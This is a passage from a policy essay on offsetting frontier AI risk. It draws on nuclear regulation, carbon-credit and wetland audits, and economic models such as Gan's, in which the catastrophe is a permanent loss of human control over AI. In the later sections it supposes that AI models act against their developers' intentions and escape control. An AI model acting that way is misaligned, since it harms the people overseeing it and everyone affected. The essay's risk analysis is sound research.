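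The NRC would at least consider the owner's argument if the added risk were small enough. Its approach lets owners drop requirements that cost a lot and achieve little, and spend the money on something more useful. The HSE's approach may preserve some wasteful precautions, but it prevents an operator from weakening a plant through a series of savings that each look reasonable. The NRC has to track cumulative changes to get the same protection.

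### Automated vehicles and positive risk balance

Under all of these rules except the vehicle exemption, a substitute is judged by whether it does the same job as a particular requirement. Debates about automated vehicles often start instead from the total number of people hurt. In 2017, a German government ethics commission concluded that automated driving is justifiable only if it promises less harm than human driving (a *positive risk balance*). This standard allows automated vehicles to cause some crashes that a human driver would have avoided, as long as they prevent more.

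Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, objects that a lower total number of deaths can hide a shift of risk onto vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. Suppose, for example, that human drivers in a region are involved in 1,000 deaths a year, and automated vehicles would cut that number to 800.

| Deaths a year | Human drivers | Automated vehicles |
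|---|---:|---:|
| People in vehicles | 700 | 400 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 300 | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 |

The risk balance is positive, but 100 more pedestrians and cyclists die each year. They didn't choose to buy the vehicles, and many get no benefit from safer seats inside. They are in a similar position to the people on the first river in Barry and Cullity's example, who are exposed to more toxin so that people on another river can be exposed to less. Koopman also points out that human drivers have a duty of care that doesn't depend on averages. A driver who runs over someone on a crossing can't defend himself by showing that he has fewer crashes than most people.

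One reply is that 200 more people would die each year if human drivers were kept, and they also have a claim to protection. Most pedestrians also ride in cars, so many of the people facing a higher risk on foot would face a lower one as passengers. The current distribution of risk has no special moral standing either, since pedestrians never agreed to the danger from human drivers. A rule against making anyone worse off could also block very useful technology, such as early airbags, which killed some children and small adults but saved many more people.

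I find the reply convincing when the choice really is between 1,000 deaths and 800, but less so when the manufacturer could make its vehicles better at detecting pedestrians before selling them widely. American regulators kept airbags but also changed the rules so that manufacturers could make them less dangerous to small passengers. Similarly, a European Commission expert group recommended in 2020 that automated vehicles reduce harm overall and that no category of road user face more risk than with human drivers.

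Separate limits take longer to verify, though. If human drivers are involved in one death per 100 million miles, an automated fleet would need about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. If one death in five is a pedestrian's, showing the same for pedestrians would take about 1.5 billion miles without a pedestrian death. Regulators could instead compare injuries, which are much more common, but they would be assuming that a fleet that injures fewer pedestrians also kills fewer.

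### Why equivalence is harder to judge across hazards

When a substitute addresses the same hazard in the same machine, the regulator can work out what to measure from the original requirement. The exit rule is about evacuation, so an evacuation test can largely settle whether a substitute is adequate. The same people also face the risk before and after the change. If the operator lets the substitute deteriorate, the regulator can usually act against the approval or licence that depends on it.

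Risks are harder to compare when they come from different hazards, even within one nuclear plant. The NRC says that owners should not accept more risk from likely events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, in exchange for less risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. It also warns that assessments of different hazards can be biased by different amounts. Analysts may use deliberately pessimistic assumptions for a hazard they haven't studied in detail, which makes a reduction in that hazard's risk look larger than it is.

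Suppose the plant's owner had strengthened a building against earthquakes instead of adding the generator, and claimed the same reduction of 0.9 in 100,000. If pessimistic assumptions had tripled the estimate of earthquake risk, the true reduction would be 0.3. The package would then add 1.2 in 100,000 rather than 0.6, putting it over the limit. Pessimistic assumptions normally make a safety assessment more cautious, but they make it less cautious when someone takes credit for reducing the exaggerated risk.

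Experience with one design may not carry over to another. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards questioned the assumption that new kinds of reactor automatically have adequate defence in depth if they comply with existing NRC rules, because the NRC based those rules on experience with conventional reactors. A regulator of frontier AI would have even less experience, and a new model may differ from the last one in ways that its developer discovers only after release.

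Some substitutions in AI could work like the wider slide on the aircraft. For example, a developer might replace a filter on dangerous biology questions with identity checks that restrict who can ask them. Testers could make the same attempts to get help with a weapon under both arrangements and compare how often they succeed. The test would miss some methods that real attackers use, but it would at least measure the danger the filter was meant to prevent. If the developer offered stronger cyber safeguards instead, the regulator could not work out from successful or failed cyberattacks how much biological risk those safeguards offset.

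## What audits and experiments found about offsets in use

Researchers who check for additionality cannot observe what would have happened without an offset, so they estimate it from forests, factories or households that resemble those in an offset programme but did not take part. They have done this most often for carbon credits. Each credit represents one ton of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, that a project claims to have removed or kept out of the air. The buyer can count it against a ton of its own emissions.

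### How many carbon credits were real

*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects. The project types covered had issued 972 million credits, about a fifth of all credits to date. The researchers estimate that about 16% of those credits represented real reductions, and that the share varied widely by project type.

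| Project type | What earned the credits | Estimated share that was real |
|---|---|---:|
| Wind power in China | Replacing electricity from fossil fuels | 0% |
| US forest management | Logging less, later or more carefully | 0% |
| Cookstoves | Giving households stoves that burn less fuel | 11% |
| SF6 destruction | Destroying a waste gas from chemical plants | 16% |
| Avoided deforestation | Protecting tropical forests | 25% |
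| HFC-23 destruction | Destroying a waste gas from making refrigerants | 68% |

The evidence does not fully support the two estimates of zero. The original studies found no statistically significant reduction, which Probst and colleagues counted as no reduction, but those studies could have missed a small effect. Probst and colleagues also found no suitable studies of waste management or industrial manufacturing, so the 16% may not hold for the rest of the market.

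The American forests show how a project can earn credits without doing anything. Under California's rules, landowners could earn credits if their forest held more carbon per hectare than the regional average for that type of forest. One study compared 90 projects with similar land outside the programme. The owners who joined had already been cutting less timber than average for decades, so they could collect credits for carbon their trees already held. Economists call this *adverse selection*, in which a rule based on an average attracts people who were already doing better than average.

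### Forest protection and the forecasts behind it

Most of the public argument about carbon credits concerns REDD+, a family of schemes that pay for the protection of tropical forests. A project forecasts how much forest would disappear without it, measures how much actually disappears, and sells credits for the difference, so exaggerating the forecast gives it more credits to sell.

*Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work* (Thales West and colleagues, 2023) compared 26 project sites with *synthetic controls*, which are weighted mixes of unprotected areas that resemble each site, including in how fast they lost forest before the project began. Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. About 94% of the credits did not represent real reductions, according to Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023).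 *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the same method on 52 projects in 12 countries. Only 19% achieved what they had reported, according to Down To Earth's *Only 19% of REDD+ tropical forest offsets meet targets*.

*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the most complete assessment so far, combined six independent evaluations of 44 projects, nearly half of those that had issued credits by 2020. Its results are more favourable to the projects. In 36 of the 44, less forest was lost than in comparable areas, although the difference was statistically significant in only 12. But together the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the independent estimates support. Nine large projects account for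 much of the excess, and without them the ratio is about 4.

One project in Peru, for example, forecast deforestation using the land just outside its boundary as a reference. That land took about 14 hours to reach on average, compared with more than 25 hours for the project's own forest, and much more of it had already been cleared. Land that is easier to reach is more likely to be cleared, so the forecast exaggerated the threat to the project. Across the 17 projects with enough data, Swinfield and colleagues attribute 57% of the excess credits to poorly matched reference areas and about 78% to the forecasting models. The shares add up to more than 100% because the projects' own satellite maps missed some deforestation, which partly cancelled the other errors. The split is uncertain. Developers could choose from several approved methods, and both they and the organisations that certified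 them clearly stood to gain from issuing more credits.

People in the industry reply that outsiders miss local threats, such as disputes over land ownership. If projects tend to start where those threats are worst, the comparison areas would be too safe and the projects would deserve more credit. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, calculated how powerful a missing factor would have to be to justify the projects' claims. They had independent estimates and certified claims for 23 projects, which together had claimed 3.9 times too much. Five had claimed no more than the estimates supported. A missing factor as powerful as travel time, the strongest one they measured, would justify the claims of five more. A factor three times as powerful would justify 17 in total and leave six unexplained,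 but nobody has identified one. The test therefore makes the industry's explanation unlikely but does not rule it out.

The independent estimates also differ. Probst and colleagues found 26 forest projects that two research teams had both assessed. One team's figures implied that 10.5% of the credits were real and the other's implied 18.5%, and the results for individual projects were only moderately correlated. Both teams' results support the conclusion that the programme issued far too many credits, but they don't establish exactly how many credits a particular project deserves, which a regulator has to know to approve a trade.

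### Wind farms that needed no help

Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, found a way to identify some bad credits without forecasting. They studied 1,346 wind farms in India, 476 of which had registered to earn credits under the Clean Development Mechanism, the United Nations programme that let rich countries meet part of their climate targets by paying for projects in poorer ones. A wind farm was supposed to qualify only if it would be unprofitable without the credits.

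A registered farm in the village of Jangi had a capacity of 91.8 megawatts. In the same year, another company built a 7.5-megawatt farm ten miles away, in a less windy spot and farther from the grid, without any credits. If the worse farm was worth building without help, the better one almost certainly was too. For 257 of the 476 registered farms, Calel and colleagues found at least one worse farm built without credits in the same state and year. Those 257 farms received 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind power, more than they would have received in a lottery among the wind farms.

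The comparison could mislead if the smaller farms had some hidden advantage, such as unusually cheap land. Calel and colleagues therefore repeated it within villages, turbine manufacturers and types of developer, and concluded that a hidden factor would have to match the programme's choice of farms almost perfectly to overturn the result. The 52% is a lower bound, because the method misses profitable farms that have no worse farm nearby for comparison. It also doesn't show whether the other 219 farms needed their credits. For the whole group's carbon savings to match its credits, those farms would have to have saved 2.12 tons of carbon dioxide per credit.

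### Whether replacement habitats worked

A carbon project can measure its result in the same unit as the harm, but acres are a poor measure of what a marsh does. The National Research Council's *Compensating for Wetland Losses Under the Clean Water Act* (2001) reviewed the American wetland compensation programme. Its committee concluded that, despite 20 years of progress, compensation was not achieving "no net loss" of what wetlands do. Ecosystem Marketplace's *Compensating for Wetland Losses Under the Clean Water Act* lists the review's other findings, including that permits were often unclear about what a replacement had to achieve and that regulators often failed to secure compliance. An expert review like this can show that failure is widespread, but not how much better the wetlands would have done under a different rule.

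Earlier local audits found even worse results. Salzman and Ruhl cite a review of 58 permits for restoration around San Francisco Bay between 1978 and 1983, in which only two projects counted as successful, and a Florida study that found a success rate of 27%. Agencies rarely inspected the sites, so a builder could save money by hiring a landscaper to make something that looked like a marsh. These audits mostly concern builders who did their own restoration, and they predate the wider use of mitigation banks and the 2008 rule on monitoring and financial guarantees.

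Newer research suggests that better enforcement would not fully solve the problem. *Spatial Selection Undermines Flood Protection in U.S. Wetland Markets*, a preprint, examines 915 markets from 1985 to 2021. On average, the wetlands that builders destroyed gave people downstream about 4.1 times as much flood protection as their replacements. Builders want land near existing towns, while restoration is cheaper where few people live, so even a healthy replacement may protect very few people.

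There is less evidence on other habitats. In 2019 zu Ermgassen and colleagues reviewed the published evaluations of biodiversity offsets around the world. About a third of the policies and projects reported no net loss. Most of these successes were in wetlands, and most of the studies measured success by area. Because the American wetland markets could preserve acreage while losing flood protection, some of the reported successes may be overstated.

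### Where the remaining harm went

The best-known example of an offset that put pollution in the wrong place is the Los Angeles car-scrapping programme, which began in 1993. Several oil companies used its credits to avoid installing equipment to capture vapours from tanker loading at their terminals. In a 1999 article, Drury and colleagues, some of whom worked for an environmental group fighting the programme, argued that these trades concentrated pollution in a few neighbourhoods where most residents were people of colour. They also reported that scrapyards had resold some of the engines and that many of the cars were near the end of their lives anyway. Their account describes well how a trade can go wrong, but it doesn't measure the effect on residents' health.

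Los Angeles also had a much larger market called RECLAIM, which began in 1994 and let factories and power plants trade permits for nitrogen oxides under a shrinking cap on total emissions. Fowlie, Holland and Mansur (2012) compared its facilities with similar ones elsewhere in California under conventional rules. On average, emissions fell about 20% more under RECLAIM. The feared pattern did not appear, since the change did not differ significantly with the income or race of the people living nearby, although an average can miss a single badly affected street.

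California's carbon market, which began in 2013, produced a similar dispute. Carbon dioxide does no local harm, but the plants that emit it also release soot and other pollutants. A 2018 study by Cushing and colleagues found that more than half of the regulated facilities emitted more in the market's first years than before, and that these facilities tended to be in disadvantaged areas. But the economy was growing, and the study didn't estimate what the facilities would have emitted without the market. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng (2023) estimated this, using a model of how wind carries pollution. They found that the gap in air pollution between disadvantaged areas and the rest had been widening before 2013 and that the market narrowed it.

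A trade can therefore create a hot spot, but doesn't always. RECLAIM and the carbon market both capped total emissions and allowed trades only within the same pollutant. The car-scrapping programme replaced pollution from thousands of cars with pollution from a few terminals.

Regulators can also use taxes to account for differences between places. Aronoff and Rafey (2023), in *Conservation Priorities and Environmental Offsets*, estimate that Florida's wetland market created $2.4 billion in net private gains between 1995 and 2020, compared with conserving the wetlands. They also estimate that a tax based on local flood risk would have prevented $1.6 billion in new flood damage and kept more than two-thirds of the gains. They disclose that members of Aronoff's immediate family held investments in two Florida mitigation banks during the research. The study has since appeared in the *American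 Economic Review* (American Economic Association, *Environmental market design*, 2026).

### Whether protection makes people take more risk

An offset could also fail because people change their behaviour in response to it. In a randomised trial in India, included in a review by Probst and colleagues, researchers gave efficient stoves to 96 of 187 households. The recipients didn't use significantly less wood than the other households. Forty percent of the recipients kept using their old stove as well, and the researchers suspected that some cooked larger meals because the new stove made cooking cheaper. Random assignment makes this comparison more trustworthy than most, but the trial covered only one project and didn't test the explanation about larger meals.

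Companies can respond in the same way. In VoxDev's *Paying to pollute* (2025), Chen, Ryan and Xu summarise their study of Chinese manufacturers that sold credits under the Clean Development Mechanism, mostly for using energy more efficiently. The companies had predicted that their emissions would fall by 20%, but emissions rose by 49% over four years, compared with 25% at companies whose applications were rejected. The economists attribute 70% of the rise to selection, because growing companies were more likely to take part, and the rest, about 15 percentage points, to companies that became more efficient and used the savings to produce more. That split depends on their model of how companies invest, and the study is an unpublished manuscript.

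Calel and colleagues cite research showing that factories in China and Russia ran overtime to produce more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, so that they could earn credits for destroying it. The gas is a by-product of making certain refrigerants, and the credits were worth much more than the refrigerants themselves.

*Risk compensation* is the idea that people respond to protection by taking more risk. In the classic study, the economist Sam Peltzman (1975) compared American road deaths after the safety rules of the 1960s with a forecast based on earlier years. He concluded that the rules had not reduced total deaths, because better-protected drivers drove more dangerously and killed more pedestrians. Like a forest project's credits, his result depended on a forecast, and critics such as Leon Robertson disputed how he had built it. Crandall and Graham (1984) found that the rules had saved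 many lives even if drivers became somewhat less careful. Cohen and Einav (2003) compared American states that introduced seat-belt laws at different times, and found that belts reduced deaths overall, with no significant sign that drivers became more dangerous to others.

A trial with taxis in Munich in the 1980s found much stronger compensation. Over three years, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as otherwise identical taxis in the same fleet without them. Observers who rode covertly as passengers reported that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove less carefully. Accidents fell across the fleet after the company made drivers pay part of the repair costs. Taxi drivers notice how well their brakes work and earn more by driving faster, but they can't feel the protection from a steering column that collapses in a crash. The difference suggests that compensation is more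 likely when people can feel the protection and gain by taking more risk.

*Moral licensing* is the separate idea that doing something good makes people feel free to do something bad. In a small 2009 experiment, people gave less to charity after writing about their own good qualities. In a 2010 experiment, people were more likely to cheat for money after shopping in an online store with mostly green products. Both results are often cited against carbon offsets, but other researchers did not find the effects when they repeated the experiments with larger groups. A 2015 review of 91 studies estimated a modest average effect, and a 2019 reanalysis found that it could be close to zero after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. These experiments also involved students and shoppers rather than companies. Regulators have better reason to worry about developers' financial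 incentives to take more risk than about moral licensing.

### Which failures better rules could prevent

Many of these failures come from weak baselines, poor measurement or conflicts of interest, and regulators can address all three. Swinfield and colleagues recommend issuing forest credits only after comparing a project's results with those in similar unprotected areas. Newer REDD+ rules still rely on forecasts, but they assign the forecasting to independent analysts and stop projects from choosing their own reference areas. Probst and colleagues found that over-crediting of cookstove projects was lowest under a method that meters household fuel use instead of asking households about it. Regulators can also measure the flood protection a marsh provides, at some cost.

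Adverse selection is harder to remove because it comes from a difference in knowledge. Owners of forests and wind farms know their own plans much better than a regulator does, and those who planned to do the work anyway can sell credits for the least. Raising the trading ratio can make this worse. Suppose a real reduction costs $20 a ton, a worthless credit costs $1 in paperwork, and buyers will pay up to $30 for permission to emit a ton. At a ratio of one to one, both kinds of seller can make a profit. If the regulator demands four credits per ton because only a quarter seem to be real, buyers will pay at most $7.50 for each credit. Sellers of real reductions then leave the market, and only worthless credits remain. A high ratio corrects for uncertainty about how well a measure works, but it can't replace a check on whether the measure is real.

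The other problem is inherent in offsetting. Subsidising a wind farm that needed no help wastes a government's money, but if the government gives it credits instead, somebody else uses them to pollute more. Calel and colleagues estimate that undeserved credits for Indian wind farms allowed an extra 28 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions. Many of the forest projects that Swinfield and colleagues studied did protect some forest, so it would have been reasonable to give them grants. As offsets, they did damage to the extent that buyers relied on the exaggerated part of their claims.

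### What carries over to rare catastrophes

The evidence about selection and incentives probably applies to frontier AI. A developer would know far better than a regulator which safety projects it already planned, and it would benefit most from offering those as offsets. The comparison between Indian wind farms suggests a test. If a smaller and poorer company publishes the same kind of safety research without credit, a large developer almost certainly didn't need credit to do so. Developers already publish safety research and give defenders access to their models for other reasons, so many offers they could make would fail this test.

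These failure rates can't be used to predict how often an AI developer's offsets would fail. An estimate that 16% of certain carbon credits were real isn't evidence of what share of a developer's hospital repairs would work. But the rates can illustrate how easily a trade can fail. In the earlier example, a developer added 30 expected deaths a year and claimed to prevent 40. If it had exaggerated as much as the typical forest project, which achieved about a quarter of what it claimed, it would have prevented only 10 deaths a year while adding 30.

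Hospital repairs may be easier to check than forests. Suppose 1,000 hospitals need repairs and the regulator picks 500 at random to go first. If 25 of the unrepaired hospitals suffer a serious cyberattack during the next year and only 10 of the repaired ones do, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The regulator could then base the credit on that measured difference, which is roughly what Swinfield and colleagues want for forests. Attackers might move on to the unrepaired hospitals, so the regulator would also have to check whether the total number of attacks fell.

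Researchers could count forests cleared and tons emitted every year in dozens of places, and they still took more than a decade to establish how badly carbon credits had failed. Regulators can't collect that kind of evidence for a biological attack that might happen once in a thousand years, because they can't wait for enough pandemics to compare a world with a model to one without it. They can test whether a safeguard stops people from getting dangerous instructions, or how quickly a laboratory can produce a vaccine, but they have to assume how those results change the chance of a catastrophe. The forest projects went wrong at the same step, when developers who gained from a high forecast chose the assumptions behind it.

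## What economic models say about buying safety for faster AI progress

When regulators have to make assumptions about how safety work affects the chance of a catastrophe, economic models can show what each assumption implies. The models' conclusions differ widely, mainly because of different assumptions about how much safety work achieves and how dangerous the world would be without further progress.

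### How fast safety knowledge would have to grow

As an illustration, suppose that risk rises with an AI system's capability (C) and falls with what people know about making it safe (S):

Risk = Cᵃ ÷ Sᵇ

The exponent *a* measures how steeply risk rises with capability, and *b* measures how steeply it falls with safety knowledge. Risk stays level only if safety knowledge grows *a/b* times as fast as capability.

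If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, safety knowledge has to grow twice as fast as capability to keep risk constant, so it must quadruple each time capability doubles. If it only doubles, risk rises by about 41%. Four doublings of capability raise it to 16 times its starting level and require 256 times the initial safety knowledge.

These exponents are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If *b* were 2, each doubling of capability would require only 41% more safety knowledge. A developer offering safety research as an offset would therefore argue for a high *b*.

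In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner describe growth models with a similar formula, in which people notice the growing danger and put more effort into safety until the risk falls. Growiec and Prettner add that a lack of coordination could prevent this, and that extinction can still happen at any time while the risk is above zero.

### Gan's model of a frontier developer

A November 2026 preprint by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, contains a much more detailed model, in which a single AI company divides its computing power, or *compute*, among three uses. At the start, 50% goes to capability research, which produces stronger AI models, 5% to safety research, and 45% to serving customers. The scenario begins when AI can automate coding and ends 18 months later with AI that outperforms the top human experts. The company's compute doubles every six months.

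The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its probability is 75% if the company keeps its original shares, which Gan calls the "full speed" plan. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes AI forecasts.

The danger has two parts. *State risk* builds up every month that a model of a given capability is in use, because the model has repeated opportunities to act against its developers' intentions. *Step risk* comes from each increase in capability, however long the increase takes. Slowing down therefore adds state risk, but it also gives researchers more time to learn before the next step.

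Suppose a company uses one model for three months at a risk of 1% a month, then trains a stronger one at a one-off risk of 8%. The total risk is about 11%. If the company waits six months instead and learns nothing, the total rises to about 14%. If it uses the extra three months to halve the risk of training the stronger model, the total falls to about 10%.

Safety knowledge lowers every later risk, as in Gan's earlier paper, and in this model the company never loses it. Half of the learning comes from studying models the company has already released, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half comes from compute spent on safety, which has diminishing returns. Doubling safety's share of compute from 5% to 10% speeds up overall learning by only about a fifth.

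A regulator then tries to make the catastrophe as unlikely as possible within two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, and no level of capability can arrive more than a year late.

### What the extra safety work achieves

| Policy | Probability of catastrophe if full speed means 75% | If full speed means 25% |
|---|---:|---:|
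| Full speed, 5% of compute for safety | 75% | 25% |
| A constant 14.8% for safety, taken from customers | 58% | 16% |
| The same cost to customers, with more safety work early on | 51% | 14% |

The best policy in the last row starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and returns to 5% about halfway through the rise in capability. Safety knowledge gained early is worth more because it protects against all the danger that follows. Customers also lose less when compute is taken from them early, because the models they lose access to are weaker.

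Gan warns that these numbers describe a conditional scenario and are not estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. Even in the scenario's best case, people would still lose control of AI with a probability of about one in seven. If customers can use all the compute that research later frees, the risk would fall from 75% to 21% when they give up 69% of their services and the company also slows its capability research.

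The results depend heavily on how productive safety research is. Gan sets that productivity by assuming that a 12-month pause at the beginning would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. If the pause lowered it only to 50%, the best policy paid for by customers would leave a 58% risk. If safety research is only a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers stay the same, the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 98%, and nearly tripling the safety share lowers it to 97%.

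A developer could easily misuse the main result to claim an offset. The same safety programme lowers the probability of catastrophe by 24 percentage points in one column of the table and by 11 in the other, so a developer would get more than twice the credit for starting with a more dangerous plan. A forest project does much the same when it exaggerates how many trees would have disappeared without it. The model also compares full speed only with other ways of finishing the same AI. If the regulator can refuse permission to build it, the plan should be compared with the risk of not building it, which the model doesn't estimate.

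### Who gives up the compute

The extra compute for safety has to come from serving customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't delay any level of capability, so this is the closest the model comes to offsetting faster progress with more safety. Taking it from capability research slows the dangerous activity itself, which resembles mitigation at source.

At the allocation in the table's second row, each percentage point moved from capability research to safety extends the 18 months by about three days. It also reduces the danger about 25% more than moving a point from customers to safety, because researchers have more time to learn. But customers have to wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will free up when it ends.

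The best source of compute for extra safety work therefore depends on how much compute customers could use after capability research ends. If they could use all of it, delaying the end of research would deprive them of a lot of compute, so the company should take the compute for safety from what customers use now. If they couldn't use any of it, the company should also take some from capability research, which would slow that research. In the baseline, the recommendation changes when customers can use about 64% of all compute after the research ends.

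The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than 64% of the compute, in which case extra safety compute should come from that research. According to Gan, Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than paying customers. That would be above the threshold if it were all capability research, but it also includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so the research share could be below 64%.

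The model leaves out some important problems. It has only one company, which faces a deadline instead of a rival and obeys the regulator. It also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms the top experts. If the danger instead continues at its final level and falls only as knowledge grows, a constant safety share close to the one in the table leaves a 99% risk. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to help derive the algebra and write the code, and reports checking all its output.

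### How much to spend and how fast to go

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones takes AI development as given and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. He starts from the roughly $10 million that US government agencies use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of economic output per person.

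In the baseline, AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and spending one year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, even if people care only about their own lives. Even this policy would only lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain figures. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in a third of the runs. In the model, spending is pointless when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. The case for spending therefore depends on the assumed effect of money on risk, just as Gan's results depend on the assumed productivity of research.

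Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, question the idea that slower progress is safer. Their argument depends on assuming that stopping progress would still be dangerous because some risky technology already exists. Further progress can then lower the total risk by bringing solutions sooner and by making people richer and more willing to pay for safety.

Suppose the world faces a 1% risk of catastrophe every year until a new technology removes it. If that takes 50 years, the chance of a catastrophe in the meantime is about 39%. If it takes 25 years, the chance is about 22%. Faster progress would be worthwhile even if it created a separate one-off risk of anything below about 22%.

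The argument is weaker if rushing makes each step more dangerous. According to a passage of the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), doing risky experiments sooner leaves their total risk unchanged unless the danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments. In that case, there is a limit to how fast progress should be, but the safest rate is still above zero if standing still carries any risk.

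For a regulator of frontier AI, the main limitation is that the model treats technology as one thing that moves faster or slower, as Gan points out. Vaccines and AI models that help design viruses can advance at different rates. A developer that wants credit for speeding up progress would need to show that its product speeds up protective technologies more than dangerous ones. The argument also assumes a planner who spends more on safety as the world gets richer, which competing companies may not do.

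### When competitors choose between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models several firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each firm has limited resources, so whatever it spends on speed it can't spend on safety. In the model, if the same total resources are divided among more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives.

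In a large enough market, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, possibly because a firm would suffer from a rival's disaster anyway. Staying out would then give up the prize without removing the danger. More resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but they can make it either safer or more dangerous depending on the size of the market. A regulator therefore can't assume that a developer with more resources will be safer.

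The effect of a safety offset depends on the trade-off between speed and safety, which also makes safety funding hard to verify. Suppose a developer already plans to spend $1 billion on safety research. It promises another $500 million as an offset, then cuts $500 million from its original plan and spends it on training a stronger model. Its accounts would show the full $500 million going to the promised research, but its total safety spending would still be $1 billion.

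A real improvement in safety can also encourage a developer to take more risk. In the formula at the start of this section, quadrupling safety knowledge halves the risk at a given capability. But a developer satisfied with the old level of risk could instead double the capability of its next model, which would cancel the whole reduction in risk. The Munich taxi drivers made a similar choice when they drove less carefully with better brakes.

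*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a related choice, in which racing developers divide the compute they buy between safety and performance. Cheaper safety methods free up money that a developer can use to get ahead, so a regulator can't measure the methods' benefit by testing a new safeguard on the old model. The methods still have value, since some developers would use part of the improvement to lower risk.

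### How a weak safety rule can backfire

Most AI products pass through several companies. One company makes a general model, and another adapts it for a use such as medical screening. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a case where both companies can make the product safer and a regulator can set a minimum safety level for either or both. In the model, a weak minimum for the second company alone can make the finished product less safe.

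In the simplest version of the model, safety is a single number and customers pay more for a safer product. For example, suppose each company earns 2 for every unit of safety in the finished product, and a company that adds *x* units pays *x*². Without a rule, each company adds 1 unit, because adding more would raise its costs by more than its earnings.

| Rule | Safety the model maker adds | Safety the second company adds | Final safety | Model maker's profit | Second company's profit |
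|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Finished product must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Model must reach 1.1 and finished product 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

A minimum of 1.6 lowers the product's safety from 2 to 1.6. Because the minimum guarantees that the second company will make up any shortfall, the model maker stops spending on safety, which saves it 1 and loses it only 0.8 in revenue. This cuts safety by 1 unit, and the second company adds back only 0.6.

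When both companies must meet minimums, the product is safer and both earn more than they did without a rule. Neither would make the extra effort alone, since another 0.1 units would cost 0.21 and earn only 0.2. When both must make it, each also benefits from the other's work. Laufer and colleagues find that well-placed rules can benefit both companies in this way, and that the backfiring effect appears under a wide range of conditions.

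The effect occurs only if the model maker would otherwise invest in safety voluntarily, because a company that invests nothing has no safety spending to cut. Customers may pay for a medical tool that makes fewer mistakes, but they have much less reason to pay for protection against a pandemic that would mostly kill other people. The economic model also assumes that the regulator can measure safety and punish violations strictly. Even so, it shows a danger in giving a model maker credit for protections that others provide. If hospital repairs or other companies' filters count in its favour, the maker has less reason to make its AI model safe.

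### Proposals to reserve a fixed share for safety

Several proposals would require or encourage developers to reserve part of their resources for safety. In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured so far to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. *Fortune* reported that year, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received the promised share.

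The promise would also have shrunk as a share of OpenAI's total compute, because it referred to the compute that the company had in 2023. If a company's compute doubled every year, 20% of its original stock would be 1.25% of its total after four years.

In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Safety funding would then grow with the budget, but the rule wouldn't determine where the money comes from. The company in Gan's model uses 50% of its compute for capability research and 5% for safety research. If a similar rule applied to compute, the company could raise safety to a third of its research compute by moving about 13 percentage points from capability research, which would slow that research, or by taking 20 points from customers without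 slowing it.

According to Gan, the AI Futures Project's 2026 proposal includes minimum compute shares for customers and for transparent safety research, limits on the AI model a developer can use for its research, and a monthly ceiling on risk. The ceiling matters because a company could meet its safety share and still become more dangerous.

A regulator can enforce a fixed share without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, and a company bound by one can't abandon safety research whenever a rival gets ahead. Fixed rules also performed fairly well when Gan assumed that the regulator had to choose one before learning how productive safety research was. As long as safety work didn't also advance capability, the chosen rule was within 0.28 percentage points of the best fixed share that a fully informed regulator could have picked.

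However, spending a fixed share of compute on safety doesn't keep risk constant. Suppose capability and total compute both double every year, and safety knowledge grows in proportion to the compute spent on it. With *a* at 1 and *b* at 0.5, safety compute would have to quadruple every year to keep risk constant, so its share would have to double. A company that started at 5% would need 80% after four years and more compute than it had in the fifth. If it kept the share at 5%, its risk would be four times as high after four years.

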